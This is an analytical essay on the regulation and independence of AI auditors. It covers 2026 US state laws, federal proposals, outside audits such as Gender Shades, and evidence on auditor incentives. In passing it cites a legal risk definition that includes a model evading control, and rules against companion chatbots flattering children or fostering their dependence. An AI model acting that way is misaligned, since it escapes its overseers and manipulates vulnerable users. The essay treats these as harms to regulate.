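AB 1405 regulates who may sell audits of the controls and processes that companies need in order to comply with state law on an AI system. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must tell the agency which standards they apply and what basis they have for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They don't take an examination, and the registry must include a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The final law requires less than an earlier draft, which would have made auditors describe their procedures in enough detail for a third party to judge whether they met recognised standards.

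If someone reports a violation, the agency may investigate and, after giving the auditor a chance to respond, remove it from the registry. The law does not establish routine inspections like the PCAOB's, which is a serious weakness because few people are in a position to complain. The auditor delivers its report to the auditee, which paid for it, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. Employees of the audit firm are probably the most likely to complain, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation.

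AB 1405 treats accountants differently from other auditors. A licensed accountant who follows the profession's own standards satisfies the bill's rules on reports and independence, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about accountants. This spares accountants double supervision, but two authorities may have to judge similar misconduct by different kinds of auditor.

SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires regular audits of companion chatbots, which can serve a user as a friend or confidant. An operator also needs an audit before it releases a modification that increases the risk to children. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Operators must send the Attorney General a summary of each audit and post a shorter summary online. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only for cause, and it stays confidential.

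The dates of the California laws may leave a gap. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains two versions of the audit rules, and the one that applies alongside AB 1405 omits the detailed independence rules in the other. AB 1405 has its own rules, but they bind only registered auditors, and registration doesn't become compulsory until the day the first chatbot audits are due. An operator that commissions its audit in 2028 could apparently hire an unregistered firm, which would have to meet few requirements beyond being "independent".

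Virginia's HB 797 would originally have had a state agency license IVOs, with an advisory board to help audit them, according to VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics. The final act, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission is required to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. The text leaves it free to advise against licensing legislation, although the Transparency Coalition describes it as having instructions to recommend such legislation.

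### What independence requires

All four Illinois and California laws allow the audited company to pay the auditor. Illinois forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bans any payment that depends on the audit's result. SB 813 has a similar rule on payment and requires fees to be at reasonable market rates. Its criteria also cover whether an IVO depends on the company's management or operations. An auditor who owned no shares in a developer but needed its permission to hire staff would fail that test.

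AB 1405 has the most detailed rules. Auditors may not evaluate a system or process they materially helped to design, so a consultant can't set up a vendor's bias controls and then audit them. Individuals may not seek a job with the auditee while auditing it. Anyone who had major responsibility at the auditee for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

But the legislature dropped a rule from an earlier draft that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for such a job as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for one has a reason to be lenient, even if they have told no one. The law lets the agency adopt further standards of independence, so it can restore stricter rules.

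### Safety and legal compliance more than ethics

Most of these laws have little to do with ethics in the wide sense. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The hiring tool could reject qualified women for years without coming close to meeting this definition. Virginia's study concerns personal injury and property damage. AB 1405 reaches further because it follows whatever state law covers. But an audit under it would show that a vendor had the controls the law requires, which may be less than applicants are owed.

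SB 1119 comes closest to an ethics audit. The harms it covers include severe psychological harm, highly offensive invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or giving "excessive praise or flattery". An elected legislature made these moral judgements about how a machine should treat a child, which answers part of the objection to leaving such choices to private standards bodies. But the legislature did not say how much praise is excessive, so two registered auditors could read the same conversations and disagree.

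### The federal dispute

The federal government has shown interest in checking frontier models but has been less clear about who should check them. An executive order of June 2026 gives officials 30 days to review powerful models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that President Trump put off signing that draft after objections from industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks.

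The White House accord of 29 September calls for outside auditors but does not specify who qualifies. A company could apparently satisfy it with a firm whose competence no authority had examined. Audit firms have criticised the omission. They are right that it matters, but they would also gain from stricter rules, which tend to keep out cheaper competitors. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, had the same interest when it supported California's AB 1405 and its chief executive testified at a hearing on the bill.

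Members of Congress have drafted their own plans. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, contains a section on audits by IVOs. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI and has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title.

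Anthropic, one of the companies that such laws would regulate, circulated a bill in Congress that would supervise evaluators much more lightly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because that wording was "not precise enough".

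In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture".

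The charge of regulatory capture usually means that established companies support rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. It has some merit here, since a newcomer approaching the frontier would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for compulsory testing. But Anthropic would bear the costs too, and it is not obviously serving its own interests by seeking to give the government power to block its training. Critics of capture should worry more about the bill's treatment of evaluators. If developers choose evaluators whom nobody licenses, compulsory testing may restrain developers less than it appears to. Licensing would help only if developers didn't control the criteria for a licence.

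### Public testing in place of private audits

A government could avoid supervising private auditors by testing the systems itself. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ specialists who test frontier models, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Government testers don't need the developer to hire them again. They can also consult officials with classified knowledge of weapons, which private firms seldom have.

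Government-run assessment is practical at the frontier because there are few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry from nothing. The paper is commenting on a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but wouldn't let it block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

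The institute concludes that CAISI's capacity would limit how effective the requirement could be. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and one evaluation takes a team a month. With one team, CAISI could examine 12 of the 20 models, and the other eight would be released unexamined. A second team would be enough if releases were evenly spaced, but they may cluster because developers tend to respond to each other's launches.

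Public testing would be much harder to extend to hiring tools, because there are many of them and employers use them on very different groups of applicants. Government teams could test the few general-purpose models that many products share, while a supervisor inspected the private auditors who check the products. The hospital would still depend on a private audit of its hiring software, but it would have some assurance because an official might check the auditor's work.

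### Objections and replies

Supervision costs money. A state agency estimated that an August 2025 draft of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors registered and shared that cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a university group or small non-profit might give up auditing. Illinois charges its administrative costs to the large developers instead. If five of them shared $5 million, each would pay $1 million, or less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. Charging developers seems better because it doesn't reduce the supply of auditors.

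Critics also doubt that officials know enough to judge auditors. Citizen Portal, which summarises public hearings, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature". Without objective standards, the chamber argued, a registry would encourage audits of questionable quality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which is sympathetic to outside assessment, acknowledges that it remains notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

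A supervisor can do useful work before that problem is solved. Its inspectors could check whether an auditor ran the tests it reported, concealed a conflict of interest or left an awkward result out of its conclusions. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe gaps in their evidence, and an inspector could compare that description with the audit files.

Judging the tests themselves will take specialists, and California may struggle to attract them. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 813 would have created an AI standards and safety commission. The final law gives the work to an existing agency with many other duties. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. This brings in knowledge quickly, but it also lets companies that will be audited advise on who should audit them. Lawmakers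 postponed the start of the registry from 2027 to 2029, which gives the agency time to learn, though the technology will keep changing in the meantime.

Political control is a harder problem. Officials who can remove an auditor's licence could press it to go easy on a favoured company or to find fault with a disfavoured one. They might also influence which groups the auditor compares in an ethics audit. Secrecy makes such pressure difficult to detect. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that only select companies would know the details of how the administration planned to vet frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any attempt to restrict a model, and possibly a congressional power to override it.

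Those safeguards would also suit the supervision of auditors. SB 813 already requires California to publish its criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 lets an auditor contest its removal. An arm's-length board offers some protection too, though less than its structure suggests. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, and in 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. Politicians have less influence over private accreditation bodies, but the industry has more because its fees support them.

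State supervision can also multiply rules. BSA, the software association, has opposed audit bills in California, and Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. A company that develops frontier models and runs a chatbot for teenagers will need an annual audit for Illinois and another every two years for California. However, SB 1119 accepts an audit done under another law if its scope is substantially similar, and SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. These provisions save work only when the laws have similar aims, so an Illinois audit of catastrophic risks would do little to satisfy California's rules on chatbots that flatter children.

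A federal supervisor could replace much of the patchwork of state rules. An earlier text of Illinois's SB 315 shows how a state can prepare for one without giving up its own protection. Under that text, developers could comply by meeting designated federal rules on catastrophic risk, provided those rules also required an independent audit at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law that overrode state rules and left evaluators unlicensed would also reduce fragmentation, but the public would lose much of the supervision that states have begun to build.

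## The case for scrutiny by outsiders whom the company does not hire

Accreditation bodies and state supervisors mostly oversee auditors whom a company has hired. But people with no contract, permission or accreditation exposed many of the best-known harms of AI. In 2016, reporters at the non-profit news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. They found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

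Outsiders can also ask questions that a client wouldn't pay for. Raji and colleagues point out that companies selling software to the police attend to what the police want, which may differ from what the communities under surveillance want. A journalist or campaign group can start from the complaints of the people affected rather than from the client's concerns, as a hired auditor usually does.

Advocates of this kind of scrutiny want outsiders to have access and legal protection. Some also fear that a growing market of hired auditors will crowd outsiders out while giving companies credibility they haven't earned. *Addressing the regulatory gap* takes a milder position, treating researchers and civil society as a vital part of a system that also includes conformity assessments and official inspections.

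### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-documented case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no special access because they used online services that the companies offered to any software developer.

Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a better test, because about 80 and 86 per cent of the people in two existing collections of faces had lighter skin. Software could score well overall on those collections while doing badly on people with darker skin. They gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

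The products were right for 88 to 94 per cent of faces overall, but their error rates were 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were of comparable quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. They found much the same pattern.

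Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results of their Gender Shades audit to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
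|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and these improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them.

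The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence because nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. The study also covered only five companies, and Buolamwini was assessing the effects of her own audit.

The follow-up also showed why someone other than the company should repeat a test. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent.

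Better classification of gender didn't make facial recognition fair in general. The US standards agency NIST later studied 189 algorithms and found that many falsely matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. An audit can also lead a company to fix the fault it measures at the expense of something it doesn't measure. To diversify its data, IBM used photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

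### Which audits lead to change

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, studied what happens after many kinds of audit. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of selected news outlets, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government agencies. They define an audit as any independent evaluation meant to hold someone accountable, which includes investigative journalism.

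Journalism had the most impressive results. Investigations by the non-profit newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of a liver-transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners often succeeded through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction in Idaho against algorithmic cuts to welfare for people with developmental disabilities.

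The effects of academic and consultancy audits were often unclear. Academics usually aimed to publish and seldom demanded specific changes. Consultancies disclosed little. HireVue had hired one but announced changes only after an advocacy group complained to a federal regulator.

This comparison probably makes journalism look more effective than it is. Birhane and colleagues examined two of the most prominent newsrooms, whose investigations are famous partly because action followed them, alongside hundreds of ordinary academic papers. They also could not count the faults that companies quietly fixed after confidential audits. Their review shows that outsiders can achieve a great deal, but it doesn't establish that a typical outside audit achieves more than a typical hired one.

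Birhane and colleagues conclude that the type of auditor and the timing of the audit matter less than what the auditor investigates, how specific the demands are and whether the findings reach people who can act on them. Gender Shades fits this account well because it named companies and measured a specific fault that they knew how to fix. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) similarly recommends that auditors state why they are assessing a system and what they hope to achieve, as well as their methods.

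### Audit-washing and ritual

The best-known warning about hired auditors comes from Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. They argued that an inadequate audit can hide a system's problems and give people permission to keep using it. They called this audit-washing and proposed specifying who conducts an audit, what it covers and which standards it applies.

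A weak audit can be worse than none. Suppose that a hospital would normally test hiring software itself, with a 40 per cent chance of noticing a serious fault. It skips the test because the software has been certified, but the certifier's audit had only a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault. Applicants are now less safe than they would have been without the audit, even if everyone acted honestly. If the hospital had never intended to test the software, though, the same audit would have helped applicants slightly.

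Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, raised a more fundamental objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditing had spread through public life with little evidence that it worked, and that the usual response to a failed audit is to demand more auditing. Auditors often can't judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they check whether an organisation has systems for controlling quality. The organisation then puts its effort into producing records that auditors can check. Power saw the result as a ritual that comforts people and displaces the judgement of those who know the work.

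Power's critique applies strongly to certificates for AI management systems, which a vendor can earn without showing that its product treats people well. It applies much less to Gender Shades, in which the auditors tested the product itself. The critique is a good reason to ask whether any given audit examined what people care about, but it doesn't show that all audits are empty.

It is harder to assess whether hired auditors crowd out outsiders. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* asks researchers to consider whose vision of auditing they have in mind, since commercial interests are shaping the field while its form remains unsettled. Hired auditors could displace outsiders if officials treated certificates as sufficient, or if laws gave access only to registered firms. Both are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether outside scrutiny declines as the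 market for hired audits grows.

A formal review can also follow scrutiny by outsiders. Outsiders exposed discrimination in Facebook's advertising without the company's cooperation. After the Department of Justice reached its settlement with Facebook, a consulting firm served as the independent reviewer and could check the remedy under the settlement's terms.

### What people in the field want

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people who conduct AI audits or whose work relates to them. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations and received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. They also interviewed leading figures in the field.

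Ninety-five per cent of respondents thought the law should require audits, although they disagreed about whether to audit every system or only high-stakes ones. Eighty-two per cent wanted compulsory disclosure of at least the main results, and 89 per cent agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems without public pressure.

Four in five of the auditors had recommended changes that the company didn't make, and 65 per cent had no commitment from the company to correct problems within a set time. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Only seven supplied any documentation, and four supplied results. Many cited client confidentiality.

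Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations:

- Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
- Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
- Require disclosure of the main findings so that other experts can review them.
- Take account of real-world harm, partly through standard procedures for reporting incidents.
- Involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
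- Evaluate auditors formally and consider accrediting them.

Seventy-five respondents ranked the last proposal, accreditation, as their lowest regulatory priority. Costanza-Chock and colleagues think it could still be useful, but warn that it must not exclude independent researchers, journalists and community groups.

The survey is better evidence of what people in the field want than of what would work. Auditors stand to gain from compulsory audits, and most respondents came from the United States or Europe. Only 11 had worked as outside auditors with no contract. Raji also co-wrote *Actionable Auditing*, *Outsider Oversight* and the review by Birhane and colleagues, so a fairly small group of researchers has produced much of the evidence for outside scrutiny.

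### Giving outsiders a formal role

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues propose institutions that would make outside scrutiny less dependent on luck. They draw on audits in other fields, such as drug safety and nursing homes, where auditors normally have some right to see confidential information. They consider the lack of access to data and systems the greatest weakness of AI auditing.

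Raji and colleagues propose vetted access, in which an outsider would apply to examine a system for a stated purpose and an oversight board might check the applicant first. The company wouldn't have to hand over its model. NIST already tests facial recognition through an interface that protects the companies' software, and an outside auditor could test hiring tools the same way. Raji and colleagues want eligibility to extend beyond academics to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups, because academics tend to favor new questions over those that matter to the people affected.

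The audit oversight board would be a public agency or an independent public-interest body, partly modelled on the US board that inspects financial auditors. It would set the expected scope and standards of audits, monitor auditors and discipline those who break the rules. An auditor that sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose its credentials. Summaries of all audit results would go into a registry, open to the public or to vetted applicants, so that a company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to hide a bad report.

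A national incident reporting system would help the board and other auditors choose their targets. Anyone could report a suspected harm, and officials could then offer contracts or prizes for investigating systems that attracted repeated complaints. There is evidence from nursing homes that this works. In one study, complaints about the homes predicted how they performed at later inspections.

Complaints can mislead, however, because some people are much more likely to complain than others. Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects ten well-connected applicants, and five complain. Another wrongly rejects 100 applicants, most of whom don't know that software was involved, and two complain. An agency that counted complaints would investigate the less harmful tool first. Raji and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest actively seeking reports from minorities. Telling applicants that software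 assessed them would also help.

Without a board to vet outsiders, companies could reasonably object to strangers examining confidential data. But the board could also refuse access, perhaps under pressure from industry or politicians, and critics who depend on its approval may become cautious. It would be safer to keep unvetted testing of public products lawful as well, so that vetted access adds to what outsiders can already do.

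### How far outsiders can see

Most outsiders have only black-box access, so they can't calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio for real applicants or discover that managers have ignored an internal warning. Companies sometimes make even public behaviour hard to study. Raji and colleagues describe social scientists working with Facebook who received incomplete data without a clear guide to what it meant.

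Vetted access would reduce this difficulty, as leaks and court orders sometimes do. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, about half of the outside auditors lacked access they needed, but so did 58 per cent of auditors working under contract. The groups were too small for the difference to mean much, but being hired evidently doesn't guarantee an auditor enough access.

Outsiders also choose systems that interest them. Newspapers prefer famous companies and shocking results, and a vendor that sells dull software to 30 hospitals may never attract a reporter. Gender Shades, for example, left out Amazon and Kairos, whose products still had large error gaps the following year. Incident reports and public funding could broaden coverage, but only a legal requirement can ensure that someone examines every high-stakes system. I therefore think outside scrutiny is a poor substitute for regular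 audits, though a very good check on them.

Some outsiders are careless or biased. They, too, choose which definition of fairness to apply, and the company may have a defensible alternative. Publication is a partial safeguard because it exposes their work to scrutiny that a client's confidential report rarely faces. One journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that their newsroom shares its methods, data and code with the company before publishing, since the company has every reason to look for mistakes. Birhane and colleagues found that The Markup's audits were often more thorough and reproducible than some academic studies.

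### Legal protection in 2026

Many companies' terms of service forbid the methods that outsiders need, such as creating test accounts or collecting data automatically. The companies have some legitimate reasons, including protecting their users' privacy, but they also use legal threats against inconvenient research. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups that had scrutinised it.

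In the United States, researchers have particularly feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2020 a federal court held in Sandvig v. Barr that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate it, and in 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted the law more narrowly in Van Buren v. United States. The Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy concerns security flaws, so it doesn't clearly cover a test for bias. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher for breach of contract or closing their account.

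The state audit laws of 2026 mainly help auditors whom companies hire. A researcher who tests the same systems uninvited gets neither the access to unredacted documents that Illinois law provides nor the protection from retaliation in California's AB 1405.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, under a procedure that took effect in October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which excludes many journalists. The right covers a social network's recommendations, but not hiring software that a vendor sells to hospitals.

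A broader safe harbour would protect anyone who tests a system in good faith, even if the terms of service prohibit it. Its conditions could include collecting no more personal data than necessary, avoiding damage to the service and telling the company about serious findings before publication, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. The company should have time to respond but no power to stop publication. Such a law would cost governments little and make outsiders more useful to the official system. From 2028, for example, outsiders will be able to read the redacted audit reports that Illinois requires and test whether the public versions of the models behave as the auditors described.

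## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Most ethics auditors need the companies they audit to hire them again, unlike journalists and academics who test products uninvited. The hiring software's vendor can choose the audit firm, negotiate its fee and decide afterwards whether to renew the contract. Defenders of this arrangement say that reputation and liability keep the firm honest, because an exposed failure could drive away other clients and lead to lawsuits. Critics reply that failures are rarely exposed while fees come in every year, so an auditor who wants to stay in business can't be strict. Both incentives are real, and the dispute is largely about which is stronger.

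### A simple model

Suppose an auditor has found that the hiring tool treats women unfairly and is deciding whether to report it. Four quantities matter:

- V is the future fees the auditor expects from the client.
- p is the chance that an adverse finding will lose the client.
- q is the chance that someone will expose a lenient report.
- L is what the auditor would lose in that case.

An honest report costs the auditor pV on average and a lenient one costs qL, so honesty costs less when pV is less than qL. If V is $400,000, p is 0.5, q is 0.02 and L is $5 million, the auditor expects to lose $200,000 by being honest and $100,000 by being lenient. The table shows how the comparison changes.

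| Situation | Cost of honesty (pV) | Cost of leniency (qL) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200,000 | $100,000 | Leniency |
| The chance of exposure rises to 5% | $200,000 | $250,000 | Honesty |
| The client can't replace the auditor, so p is zero | $0 | $100,000 | Honesty |
| The auditor also hopes to sell the client $600,000 of advice | $500,000 | $100,000 | Leniency |
| The auditor is a small firm with only $1 million to lose | $200,000 | $20,000 | Leniency |

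The last row shows a weakness in the argument from liability. A firm worth $1 million can lose only that much, even if a court awards $5 million in damages. Honesty would then be more profitable only if the chance of exposure exceeded 20 per cent. In ethics auditing that chance is probably low, since unfair rejections are rarely discovered.

The model leaves out the many auditors who would report the fault whatever the consequences for them, and others who would sincerely persuade themselves that it wasn't serious. It also assumes that the auditor has already found the fault. Looking for faults takes time, and an auditor who doesn't intend to report any can save money by not looking. Setting p to zero removes the reason to please the client but doesn't give the auditor a reason to work hard. The model also leaves out reputation. Relying parties want strict auditors, but if the companies do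 the hiring, a reputation for leniency can bring in business.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court introduced annual environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. The plants hired and paid private auditors, who were supposed to measure air and water pollution in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

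The safeguards failed. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

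- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

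The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. At those plants, 93 per cent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but only 41 per cent of the engineers' readings were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

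The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were less likely to report compliance at plants in the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the project, reports a 28 per cent reduction. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old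 system. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

In the model's terms, random assignment reduced p and the repeat visits raised q. If an auditor falsified ten readings and the engineers had a 20 per cent chance of repeating each one, they had an 89 per cent chance of repeating at least one. But the four reforms were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. However, every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison.

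Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, leniency would still help auditors win business despite the repeat visits. If nobody checked the work, an assigned auditor could take a side payment from the plant or skip the measurements.

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so officials can't influence the choice either. Plants pay for their own audits again, but at a fixed price. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the research, reports that academic experts recheck the auditors' work. It attributes the reform partly to unusual conditions, including a court order requiring the audits and broad agreement among plants, auditors and officials that the old system wasn't working. AI companies that are satisfied with their auditors have less reason to welcome such a change.

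The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but ethics audits are harder to recheck than pollution readings. A second auditor could recalculate the hiring tool's impact ratio from the raw records and discover that the first auditor had made it up. But rechecking is much less useful when two competent auditors could disagree, for example about which applicants were qualified.

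### Factory inspections

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, pay and fire exits. This work is closer to ethics auditing than pollution measurement is, because auditors have to interview people and use judgement. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company.

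Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit (about 5.9 per audit compared with 6.5). They reported 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Training was associated with a larger difference than payment. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two.

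Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the results. Managers at the auditing company also told them that a factory's record did not influence who paid. But nobody randomly assigned who paid, and the researchers counted reported violations without an independent measure of the true number, so some factories may really have been better run when they paid.

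The difference is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. This may be because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little power over the auditor. If so, letting a company choose its auditor does more harm than letting it pay. But the two settings differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

Research on car inspections also suggests that it matters who chooses the inspector. Raji and colleagues review studies showing that drivers who can choose an inspector favour lenient ones, and that they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. This behaviour corresponds to a high p in the model.

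### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. The loan contract shows exactly how much a downgrade would cost the agency's client. Under one $2.25 billion credit line for Walt Disney, for example, a cut from A+ to A would have cost nothing, but a cut to A- would have raised annual interest by up to about $225,000.

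Agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when a downgrade would cost the client more. An increase of one standard deviation in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or 26 per cent of the average rate. The effect was strongest for the clients likely to be most profitable to the agency. It also appeared among firms hurt by a sharp and very public fall in commodity prices, whose troubles the agencies could hardly have missed.

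The study also casts doubt on liability as a deterrent. The two largest agencies, S&P and Moody's, paid large settlements to the US government for inflating the ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the link between a client's costs and its chance of a downgrade. The settlements concerned a different product, so the agencies may have thought it unlikely that anyone would pursue them over corporate loans, but a large L evidently does little to deter them when q seems small.

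The banks that made the loans protected themselves by charging interest margins about 6 per cent higher when the conflict of interest was one standard deviation greater. They were also more likely to sell those loans, and the investors who bought them, such as mutual funds, demanded much less extra return for the conflict than the banks did. A hospital that relies on a vendor's ethics audit is probably more like those investors than the banks, since it seldom knows enough to discount the result.

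Other research on ratings is more favourable to payment by the client. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did before 1974, and that the gap disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

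*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) suggests that S&P's higher ratings may partly reflect better information, even though they look like evidence of bias. Ratings from agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with ratings from agencies paid by investors, possibly because companies shared more confidential information with an agency they had hired.

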